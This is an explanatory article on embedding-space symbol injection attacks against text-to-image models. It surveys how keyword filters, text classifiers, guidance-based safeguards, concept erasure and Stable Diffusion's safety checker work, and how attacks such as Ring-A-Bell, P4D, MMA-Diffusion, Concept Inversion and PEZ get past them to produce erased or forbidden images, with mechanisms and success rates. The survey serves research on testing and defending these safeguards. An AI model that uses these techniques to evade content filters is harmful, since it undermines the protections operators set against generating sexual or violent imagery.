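# Embedding-space symbol injection attacks on text-to-image models

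## How an image model reads a prompt and where its safeguards act

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A component called the text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers, and embedding-space symbol injection attacks exploit this step. The attacker adds tokens (words or word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary) to a prompt, or searches for a new string of them, until the encoder's output represents a concept that the prompt's words do not name. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Neither a moderator nor a list of banned words flags it, and the model draws the forbidden content.

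Vocabulary substitution has the same goal but uses ordinary language. The attacker replaces a sensitive word with another word or phrase that leads to a similar image. Researchers have not settled on names for the two approaches. *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "pseudoword-based" attacks, which correspond to symbol injection, with attacks in which a large language model rewrites the prompt as fluent prose. A pseudoword here is a meaningless string or a learned vector that the model treats as a word for some concept.

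Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, that most of the early attacks and defences were tested on one model family, Stable Diffusion. Its code and weights have been public since August 2022, so anyone can examine each stage between the typed prompt and the finished image. Newer models add other text encoders, such as T5, or use them as replacements.

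### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a golf ball on wet grass" into Stable Diffusion version 1. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens by byte pair encoding, which keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into fragments. It then adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to 77 positions. A lookup table maps each token to a vector of 768 numbers, called its token embedding. At this stage, the vector for "ball" is the same whether the prompt is about golf or dancing.

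The text encoder then processes the 77 vectors together. It is a transformer, a network in which each position can use information from other positions, so the output vector for "ball" reflects the "golf" before it. The output is called the prompt embedding, and a tutorial on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, gives its size as 77 × 768, one vector for each position. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* says the encoder is an existing version of CLIP that was kept fixed while the developers trained the rest of the model. OpenAI had trained CLIP to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, so texts that describe similar pictures tend to lie close together in CLIP's embedding space, even if they share no words.

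The picture starts as random noise. Stable Diffusion follows the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, who saved computation by working on a compressed form of the image, the latent. An autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each. A second network, the U-Net, removes noise from this grid step by step. The prompt reaches the U-Net through layers of cross-attention, which compute

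$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt embedding, and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. Each region of the image receives a mixture of information from the 77 positions, weighted by how well the region's query matches each key.

The U-Net learns its task from captioned images. The developers add a known amount of noise to an image's latent, and the network has to predict that noise. Training minimises the loss

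$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $z$ is the latent of a training image and $c$ is the prompt embedding of its caption. The step $t$ sets how much noise to add, $\epsilon$ is the noise, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and $z_t$ is the resulting noisy latent. The function $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net, with weights $\theta$. The double bars with the exponent give the sum of squared differences between the true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, noise samples and steps. Training adjusts $\theta$, but an attacker can use the same expression to hold $\theta$ fixed and adjust $c$ until the predictions fit an image that contains the forbidden thing.

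When the model generates an image, it makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right],\qquad \alpha>1.$$

The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution to the prediction, and $\alpha$ is usually around 7.5. After about fifty steps, the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

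### Five places for a safeguard

Suppose an operator wants to forbid golf balls. The simplest measure is a keyword filter, which rejects any prompt whose text contains a listed term such as "golf ball". A text classifier instead classifies a numerical representation of the whole prompt, so it can in principle reject a description of a golf ball that never uses the name. Both act before generation starts and leave the image model unchanged.

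A guidance-based safeguard acts during denoising. It alters the noise prediction and leaves the weights alone. The simplest version is a negative prompt: the operator puts the prediction for "golf ball" in the place of the prediction without a prompt in the guidance formula, and every step then moves towards the user's prompt and away from golf balls. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a more selective version, which makes a third prediction for a text $c_S$ that describes the unwanted content:

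$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\right],$$
$$\gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. It is zero wherever the user's prompt does not steer the image towards the unwanted content, as judged by a threshold the operator sets, so a harmless prompt should produce almost the same image as it would without the correction. In most settings, the correction also starts only after the first several steps, which preserves the layout of the picture.

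Concept erasure goes further and changes the weights. The example that recurs throughout the attack literature is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, began with the distribution of images they wanted the edited model to have:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The original model has weights $\theta^*$ and the edited one $\theta$. An image $x$ becomes less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a training target for the noise prediction:

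$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

The bracketed term comes from classifier-free guidance, but here it is subtracted. If the original network predicts 0.2 at one point in the latent without a prompt and 0.5 for "golf ball", then with $\eta=1$ the edited network is trained to predict −0.1 for "golf ball". A frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets, so the procedure needs no new images, only the concept's name and 1,000 small training steps.

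The effect of ESD depends on which weights it edits. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers and weakens the concept mainly when the prompt names it, which suits an artist's style. ESD-u edits the other layers of the U-Net and is meant to remove the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u on ten everyday object classes, using an image classifier to check the results. Before erasure, the classifier recognised a golf ball in 97.4% of the images for that prompt, and afterwards in 5.8%. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 76.1% to 65.6%. After churches were erased, the edited model left out the crosses, but the classifier still recognised its buildings as churches more than half the time.

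ESD leaves the text encoder unchanged. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), other erasure methods fine-tune the encoder, and the edited encoder can be reused in other image models that depend on CLIP.

The last safeguard is the safety checker, which examines the finished image. The checker released with Stable Diffusion had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out its design from the code (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). It uses CLIP's image encoder to turn the picture into a vector, then compares that vector with 17 stored ones, each the embedding of a text that names a sensitive concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The checker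 lowers these thresholds when the picture resembles one of three further "special care" concepts.

Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can switch off the safety checker or the guidance. Gandikota and colleagues proposed erasure as the remedy because it changes the model's weights, and wrote that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". But Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging* (P4D), found altered prompts that brought erased content back. Across the safeguards they tested, which included ESD, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, about half of the benchmark prompts that had looked safe could be altered to get past the safeguards.

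### The findings of 2022

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (June 2022), Daras and Dimakis asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the subtitles came out as gibberish. When they typed pieces of the gibberish back in as prompts, one piece produced vegetables and another fairly reliably produced birds. A third produced insects in only about half of the images, and many others produced nothing consistent. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the strings lay close to real words in the space of CLIP's text encoder. They warned that such strings might get past text filters, and suggested that someone with access to CLIP could search for them directly.

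Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, doubted that DALL-E 2 had a vocabulary of its own. The string for birds shares its opening tokens with the Latin names of two bird families, which may explain much of the effect. Millière then made up words by joining pieces of the words for one thing in several languages. These strings would mean little to most readers, but they produced images of birds, butterflies and lizards. Some also worked in DALL-E mini, which has a different architecture and tokenizer, while others produced unrelated images, such as mushrooms for one of the butterfly words. Millière concluded that filters based on word lists would be easy to evade.

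In October of that year, Rando and colleagues showed that hand-written prompts in plain English could pass Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The checker compared a single vector for the whole image with vectors for sensitive concepts, so a picture full of harmless detail could pass even if part of it plainly showed one of those concepts. The team also recovered 15 of the 17 hidden concepts exactly, and the other two very nearly, by running lists of candidate words through CLIP and looking for matches. All 17 were sexual, so the checker did not screen for violence.

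These results showed that the safeguards had gaps, but not how many. A developer checking whether a concept has really been erased cannot rely on someone happening to think of the right prompt. Chin and colleagues objected that finding prompts by hand does not scale. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) made the same objection in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* and called the manual approach cumbersome. Both teams built programs that search for prompts automatically.

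### Soft prompts, hard prompts and access

Automatic search is difficult because the vocabulary is discrete. Every stage of the model from the token embeddings onwards is a smooth function, so a search can use calculus to work out how a small change in any number would affect the noise prediction. But a user can type only tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

Researchers working on language models had already met this problem, and their terms are now used for image models too. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely adjustable vectors that need not match any real token. Sixteen vectors of 768 numbers each give 12,288 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the billions of weights in a large image model. Gradient descent optimizes soft prompts well, but users can't type them into a text box, and a soft prompt that works in one model often fails in others. A hard prompt consists of real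 tokens and can be typed as text.

Projection turns a soft prompt into a hard prompt by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding in the vocabulary. In a toy vocabulary with two numbers per token, suppose "apple" is at (1, 0), "brick" at (0, 1) and "cloud" at (−1, 0). If a search arrives at the soft vector (0.8, 0.3), projection replaces it with "apple", which is 0.36 away, while "brick" is 1.06 away. The hard prompt therefore differs from what the search found, and any benefit from the 0.3 in the second coordinate is lost. In a space of 768 dimensions the loss can be large, so a method that succeeds with soft prompts may fail when it has to produce text.

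An attacker's search method depends on how much of the target they can inspect. With white-box access, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients through them. P4D needs this access and a second copy of the model without the safeguard. An attacker with that copy could simply use it, so P4D makes most sense as a test that developers run on their own safeguards. With encoder-only access, the attacker has a text encoder like the target's but not the image model. Hsu and colleagues designed Ring-A-Bell for this case. It prepares its prompts offline and then tries them on the target. With query-only access, the attacker can only submit prompts and see the results. In *Reason2Attack*, Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of access, with a service that returns either an image or a notice of refusal.

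The literature often divides attacks into white-box and black-box, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues, for example, uses only these two categories. Hsu and colleagues count Ring-A-Bell as black-box because it never accesses the target's weights, but using it against a model whose text encoder differs from the one used in the search is harder than that label suggests.

### Test prompts and detectors

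Most researchers compare safeguards or attacks using a common set of prompts called I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published alongside Safe Latent Diffusion. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The team chose 26 keywords for seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. For each keyword, they searched Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, and took the prompts behind the top 250 results.

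Lexica matched the keyword against images rather than prompts, so the I2P prompts themselves often look harmless. An automatic toxicity score flagged only 1.5% of them, but detectors judged as inappropriate 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them. Because these prompts can produce forbidden images without an attack, an attack's success rate on them is hard to interpret unless the unaltered prompts have been run through the same model for comparison.

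Most judgments of whether an image is inappropriate come from two detectors, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 detects a wide range of offensive or disturbing content. Schramowski and colleagues ran both and counted an image as inappropriate if either one flagged it. Q16 raises many false alarms. Under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the measured rate of inappropriate images fell to 9%, but they estimated that the false-positive rate was about the same, so the true rate may have been close to zero.

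NudeNet's results depend on which body parts a study counts. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals. Gandikota and colleagues reported a broader set of classes and generated one image per I2P prompt. By their count, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and ESD-u produced 134. They noted too many false positives for one class and checked those images by hand.

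## Why a prompt without a forbidden word can carry a forbidden concept

A keyword filter compares strings, but the image generator receives the prompt as an embedding. It draws a golf ball if that embedding is close enough to those of captions for pictures of golf balls. Many different strings can produce such an embedding. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which gives nearly six billion billion possible four-token sequences. Banning 20 tokens rules out fewer than 0.2% of these sequences.

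A toy encoder shows how this helps an attacker. Suppose each piece of text has a vector of two numbers, and the encoder adds the vectors. The first number measures how strongly the text suggests a garden, and the second how strongly it suggests a golf ball.

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| garden | (1, 0) |
| tee | (0.1, 0.45) |
| dimple | (0, 0.5) |
| golf ball | (0, 1) |

The operator's filter lists "golf" and "ball". An attacker who wants a golf ball in a garden needs a prompt whose vector is close to (1, 1), the sum for "garden" and "golf ball". The prompt "garden tee dimple" gives

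$$(1,0)+(0.1,0.45)+(0,0.5)=(1.1,\,0.95).$$

Adding both "dimple" and "tee" to "garden" reduces the squared distance from the target from 1 to $0.1^2+0.05^2=0.0125$. Adding only "dimple" leaves a squared distance of 0.25, and adding only "tee" leaves 0.3125. Each word supplies about half of the concept, and the filter would block neither.

The operator could add "tee" and "dimple" to the list, but the filter would then reject requests for tee shirts and smiling faces, and the attacker could still look for other tokens. Real attacks work the same way, except that each vector has hundreds of numbers and a program does the searching. Ring-A-Bell, for example, sets its target by adding a concept direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt.

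### Where real encoders depart from addition

In CLIP's text encoder, the vector for a word also depends on its neighbours and on word order. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how closely a prompt's embedding still resembles the sum of its words' embeddings. They took 5,000 pairs of words, such as "bird" and "swamp", encoded one prompt for each word and one for both, and computed the cosine similarity between the joint embedding and the sum of the two single ones. Three versions of CLIP averaged between 0.87 and 0.91. Word2Vec, an older model that gives every word a fixed vector, scored 0.99. BERT, a language model whose vectors depend heavily on context, scored 0.79. Zaazou and Thomas concluded that CLIP treats a prompt almost as a bag of words.

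The CLIP scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts for two different words already had an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.70. For two vectors of length one with similarity $\rho$, the similarity between either vector and their sum is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

The CLIP version that scored 0.87 had an average $\rho$ of 0.65, which gives 0.91, so the prompt for "bird" alone would be at least as close to the sum as the prompt that contains both words. The comparison with BERT is more informative. BERT's single words overlapped about as much (0.66), but its joint embeddings were further from the sum, so context probably matters less in CLIP. Addition explains why a search for substitute tokens can succeed, but it doesn't reliably predict which tokens will work.

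In *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched for four tokens that, when added to a prompt for one harmless object, would make Stable Diffusion draw another instead. They tested all 20 pairings of an original object and a different target among cars, dogs, people, birds and knives. Their search had access to CLIP but not to the image generator. To imitate a word filter, they removed the 20 tokens closest to the target's name from the vocabulary. With the tokens they found, 81.8% of 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed the target without the original object. Four random tokens achieved this in 0.1% of images, so suitable strings are rare and an attacker has to search for them.

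Some successful strings used related words that had not been banned, such as a make of car. In another case, four tokens together turned a car into birds, while each token alone left the car in place. Yang and colleagues called all four unrelated to birds, although at least one is a word people often use about birds. Adding the token vectors could explain how several weak associations build up, as "tee" and "dimple" do in the toy example. It explains less easily why the car disappeared, because a plain sum still includes the vector for "car" unless the other tokens happen to cancel it.

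The same team found that closeness in the text encoder's space doesn't guarantee a similar picture. They had ChatGPT write 100 sentence templates and filled each one with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person". Prompts built from the same template often had similar text embeddings even when they named different subjects, but the generated images grouped by subject. A search based only on text distance can therefore find a prompt that resembles the target sentence but produces a picture of something else. Yang and colleagues added the embedding of a picture of the target to their search, and this contributed more to its success than the text did.

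The toy example also reduces a prompt to a single vector. CLIP does compute one, and *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) explains that it comes from the output at the end marker alone. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the text at that position, but Stable Diffusion also uses the vectors for the words and the padding. Two prompts that match closely at the end marker can therefore still produce different images if their other vectors differ.

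### Word lists, classifiers and erasure fail separately

Researchers who report that a prompt bypasses a model's safeguards may mean any of three things, each of which can happen without the others: the prompt passed a word list, it passed a classifier that judges meaning, or it revived a concept that erasure had detached only from its usual words. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish word lists, meaning-based classifiers and concept erasure in *MacPrompt*, and observe that most attacks target either the filters or the erasure.

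A prompt that passes a word list can still be caught by a classifier. *Patronus* (2025) describes the prompts from the attack MMA-Diffusion as close in meaning to the originals but free of the unsafe words that a detector would flag. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) ran MMA-Diffusion against a trained text classifier, and only 2.67% of its prompts got through. This may be because, as Zhang and colleagues write in *Reason2Attack*, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell try to recover the sensitive meaning in the encoder's space, and a classifier can detect that meaning. Detection gets easier as the attack matches its target more closely. In the toy example, a classifier given the vector (1.1, 0.95) would find 0.95 for golf balls and reject the prompt.

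The classifier has this advantage only if it represents the prompt much as the generator does, and usually it doesn't. Li and colleagues point out that filters and generators typically differ in their tokenizers, encoders and training goals. A filter has to decide whether a prompt is safe, while a generator's encoder has to preserve whatever affects the image. Rewording a prompt can therefore greatly lower its risk score while barely changing the image. Ye and colleagues observed a related effect in Stable Diffusion, where certain strings kept their visual meaning although their textual meaning had drifted.

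Li and colleagues built an attack that exploits this mismatch and prepares its prompts without querying the target. Across six combinations of filter and generator, it succeeded in 29.2% of attempts as measured by one image detector and 33.3% as measured by another. These rates were about 8 and 12 percentage points above those of the strongest earlier attack. Most attempts still failed, so the mismatch weakens text classifiers but doesn't make them useless.

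*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), which proposes a detector that examines the partly denoised image, reports a less favourable result for classifiers. It compares filters by ROC AUC, which measures how well a filter ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On prompts from three automated attacks, including MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, six text filters that judge meaning scored between 0.35 and 0.65, and a word list scored between 0.18 and 0.33. But each prompt was labelled by whether the resulting image was unsafe, so a filter that blocked every attack prompt with the same high score would still get 0.5. The filters therefore could not predict which attacks would work, but this does not contradict the very low pass rate that Li and colleagues measured for MMA-Diffusion.

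In the reverse case, a familiar kind of false alarm, the word list rejects a prompt that the classifier passes. For example, a list containing "golf" rejects "a Volkswagen Golf parked in a garden", but a competent classifier identifies the subject as a car and passes the prompt.

Reviving an erased concept depends instead on how far the erasure reached beyond the words used to train it. In the toy example, the developers might train the image model to draw something else when it receives (0, 1), the vector for "golf ball". "Garden tee dimple" produces (1.1, 0.95), which may never have come up in that training, so the edit may or may not carry over to it. Hsu and colleagues designed Ring-A-Bell to exploit this weakness. They argued that safeguards mostly filter out words related to a concept or break the link between those words and the concept, leaving less obvious associations in place.

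An ordinary description can make a model draw an object without naming it, even after that object has been erased from the model. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested erasure on 79 kinds of everyday object, using prompts that either named the object or described it, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for a dog. When the prompt named the object, an erasure method called MACE reduced the share of images containing it from 94.3% to 1.4%. With long descriptions, the reduction was smaller, from 76.8% to 29.5%. Wei and colleagues also checked that human readers understood the descriptions. A classifier that recognized the described objects equally well could have blocked prompts that a list of names would miss and that still made the erased model draw the object.

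Some prompts pass a filter but don't produce the forbidden concept, because the generator can't connect the text with it. Descriptions of celebrities that leave out their names will pass a filter that checks for a list of names, but they rarely produce the right face. Even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the intended person in only 4% of images when Wei and colleagues gave it short descriptions.

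An erased concept can also be revived without any text for a filter to inspect. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that make the model less able to draw it. They tested both kinds on ten types of object and three art styles. UCE, a steering method, edits the cross-attention weights so that the concept's name produces something else. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. Its last row instead gives the share in which the classifier correctly recognised unrelated concepts.

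| Test | UCE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the concept | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Optimised tokens | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Learned vector | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 52.8% |

A learned vector goes directly into the model, so neither a word list nor a text classifier checks it. The high figure for UCE therefore reflects what the edited model can still draw and doesn't measure how well text filters work. STEREO resisted much better, but it made the model worse at drawing other things.

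Lu and colleagues also ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the edited model. The concept reappeared in 42.7% of images with UCE and 3.2% with STEREO. When the original model ran the first 10 steps, the figures rose to 62.1% and 21.2%, though some of the increase may come from the original model's contribution to the images. Still, the UCE model could evidently finish an image of a concept that it no longer generated when prompted with the concept's name.

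The weakness extends beyond early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted Ring-A-Bell to newer models and found that two existing erasure methods, including UCE, gave only partial protection, especially in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Unlisted words and harmless-looking prompts

Prompts from these attacks can look suspicious even without any listed words, and some do contain listed words, although researchers often describe the prompts as benign-looking. Even in the toy example, a golfer might guess what "garden tee dimple" is about.

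Some attack prompts still contain explicit unsafe keywords, although *Wukong* attributes the poor results of its word list to their absence. Hsu and colleagues reported that their unedited Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity often kept sensitive words, and that several commercial services blocked nearly all of them. The same attack revived erased concepts in models without a text filter. Against ESD, it raised the share of images with nudity from 12.6% for the original prompts to 35.8%, a failure of erasure that a simple word list would have prevented.

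Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoPrompt* by rejecting every attack prompt that contained a word from their lists of 23 nudity terms and 17 violence terms. Ring-A-Bell then succeeded at most 2.5% of the time against any of four protected models, while P4D succeeded between 9.5% and 67.9% of the time. A short word list therefore stops some optimised prompts but misses many others.

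A search keeps returning banned words unless something prevents it, because a concept's name is usually the most direct way to reach its embedding. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in their own attack, in which a language model writes a readable ending for an ordinary prompt. The filter blocked 2% of the results when the search penalized banned words and 87% when it didn't. Removing the penalty also reduced the attack's success rate from 61.5% to 9.5%.

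Most optimised prompts that avoid listed words are still gibberish, which a human moderator would notice. But strange text doesn't prove an attack. In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), Ring-A-Bell's prompts fell far outside normal language, but a gibberish detector also flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts, which ordinary users wrote.

Attack prompts that look harmless mostly come from vocabulary substitution. To test its defence, *AEGIS* (2026) used a language model to replace unsafe words with ordinary ones that suggest a similar image. The resulting prompts can read as normal sentences, which neither a word list nor a gibberish check would flag.

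## Trainable tokens fitted to the model itself: Concept Inversion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk

A developer who has erased golf balls from a model can test the result by searching for an input that brings them back. Anyone with the edited weights can base this search on the model's own noise predictions rather than on text similarity. Concept Inversion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk do this by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting a few token vectors until the model's predictions fit a picture of the erased concept. Concept Inversion feeds the resulting vector directly into the model, while P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk convert theirs into tokens that a user could type.

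### Learning a word from pictures

Concept Inversion adapts a technique for personalising image models. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion so that a user could supply three to five photographs of an object, such as a particular teapot, and then ask for that teapot in new scenes. The method adds a pseudo-word, written $S_*$, to the vocabulary and learns a token embedding $v$ for it:

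$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y,v),t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "a photo of $S_*$", and $c(y,v)$ is its prompt embedding when the pseudo-word has the vector $v$. The rest is the model's ordinary training loss, computed on the user's photographs, and gradient descent adjusts $v$ to reduce it. Gal and colleagues started from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat", and ran 5,000 steps on two GPUs. The image model and its text encoder stayed fixed, so the new word could only produce images the model could already generate.

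In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) applied textual inversion to models from which a concept had supposedly been erased. They tested five erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, and two guidance-based safeguards (negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion). Their attacker has the protected model's weights, knows which safeguard it uses, and can collect example images from a search engine. The attacker may not change the weights, because an attacker who could would be able to retrain the model on pictures of the missing concept.

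For everyday objects, Pham and colleagues used 30 example images and 1,000 steps on one GPU. They then generated 500 images per object and used a classifier to identify them. The table gives the average share of recognised images over ten objects. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 77.9%.

| Safeguard | Prompt names the object | Learned vector replaces the name |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
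| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% |

Results for individual objects varied widely around these averages. With ESD, the learned vector brought parachutes back in 94.2% of images but golf balls in only 28.6%. With Forget-Me-Not, churches and springer spaniels did not come back at all. Pham and colleagues overstated these results when they wrote that their attack fully circumvents all seven methods. They acknowledged a few failures, and noted that the models that resisted the attack could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

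Results for other kinds of concept were similar. The safeguards had reduced a celebrity detector's recognition of two actors to about 8%, and the learned vectors raised it to roughly two thirds. For art styles, 50 people rated from one to five how well images matched an artist's work, and the learned vectors raised the average rating from 1.31 to 3.7. For nudity, Pham and colleagues put one learned vector in front of every I2P prompt and counted exposed body parts. The average count was about 100 for the unedited model, 26 with the safeguards and 171 with the learned vector. It could exceed the unedited model's count because the vector added nudity to every prompt, including the majority that didn't call for it.

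Ordinary textual inversion failed against negative prompts, and a small calculation explains why. Suppose that at one point in the latent the model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "golf ball". With a guidance strength of 7.5, an unprotected model then uses

$$0.2+7.5\,(0.5-0.2)=2.45.$$

A negative prompt replaces the unconditional prediction of 0.2 with the prediction for "golf ball", which is 0.5. A vector that matches "golf ball" perfectly also predicts 0.5, so the difference is zero and the guided prediction is only 0.5. To restore the guided prediction to 2.45, the vector would have to predict 0.76, well above the 0.5 that the name itself produces. Pham and colleagues therefore changed the loss to compare the guided predictions with and without the safeguard. They did the same for Safe Latent Diffusion, whose correction at each step also depends on earlier steps. Computing every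 step would have taken too much memory, so they used an evenly spaced sample of steps. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion resisted the attack best, but it could also change the whole subject of a picture.

### What a recovered concept proves, and where it matters

If textual inversion could teach any model any concept, we could learn nothing about erasure from these results. To check this, Pham and colleagues tried it on four film characters, two of whom appear often in Stable Diffusion's training images and two rarely or never. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving the zeros out of one model's training data. In both experiments, textual inversion worked clearly worse for concepts that were rare or absent in the training data. It did not fail completely, so a partial recovery is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than a near-perfect one.

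*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a related technique, leaving the prompt empty and searching for starting noise from which an erased model would redraw a given picture. An unconstrained search could make even a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, reproduce the target, so a successful reproduction does not prove that an erased model retains the concept. In Stable Diffusion 1, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers and a learned word of only 768, so the noise can store much more of a particular picture. Concept Inversion is therefore probably less prone to this error. Xiang and colleagues then penalised the implausible denoising paths behind the false recoveries and, in tests of twelve erasure methods, still recovered erased concepts without any text. This supports the view that many of these methods cut the link between a concept's name and its picture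 but leave much of the ability to draw it.

Pham and colleagues found that a vector fitted to a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased also produced that style in the original Stable Diffusion. They similarly took this to mean that erasure had moved the concept to a different place in the token space.

Users cannot type a learned vector into a prompt, and those who run the model locally could usually retrain or replace it. Concept Inversion therefore matters most as an attack on services that run a protected model and let customers upload learned embeddings. For this reason, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) treat learned embeddings as a separate kind of input in *M-ErasureBench*. They found that erasure methods that did well against text prompts largely failed against learned embeddings.

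Customers of such a service would not normally have the edited weights. They could learn the vector on a public copy of Stable Diffusion and hope that it transfers. Weng and colleagues also include this case. Chin and colleagues ran a version of this test for nudity as a comparison for P4D. Vectors learned from the unprotected model alone got past ESD for 11.9% of prompts, and past Safe Latent Diffusion for 13.7% at its maximum setting and 35.7% at its strong one. These rates are not directly comparable with the averages for objects, but much of Concept Inversion's success seems to come from fitting the vector to the protected model.

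### PEZ: searching with vectors but testing real tokens

A typed attack needs a hard prompt. Projecting a finished soft prompt onto the nearest real tokens usually ruins it, as the toy example with "apple" and "brick" suggested. The obvious alternative is to project after every step, but the search can then get stuck. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, offered a compromise called PEZ, which P4D later adopted. PEZ keeps a soft prompt $S$ in memory but measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at its projection, the hard prompt $H$:

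$$H=\mathrm{Proj}(S),\qquad S\leftarrow S-\lambda\,\nabla_H\mathcal{L}(H).$$

The gradient $\nabla_H\mathcal{L}(H)$ indicates how the loss would change if the real tokens' vectors moved slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. The program applies the step to the soft prompt, not the hard one.

In a one-token example with the toy vocabulary, "apple" is at (1, 0) and "brick" is at (0, 1). The search starts at "apple", where the gradient gives a step of (−0.3, +0.3). The soft vector moves to (0.7, 0.3), which is still closest to "apple". A method that projects after every step would put the vector back at (1, 0), compute the same gradient again and stay at "apple". PEZ keeps (0.7, 0.3), so small steps in a consistent direction can add up until the token changes. It measures the gradient at the hard prompt, which is still "apple", so the next step is the same and the soft vector reaches (0.4,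 0.6). That point is 0.57 from "brick" and 0.85 from "apple", so the hard prompt changes to "brick", and PEZ measures the next gradient there.

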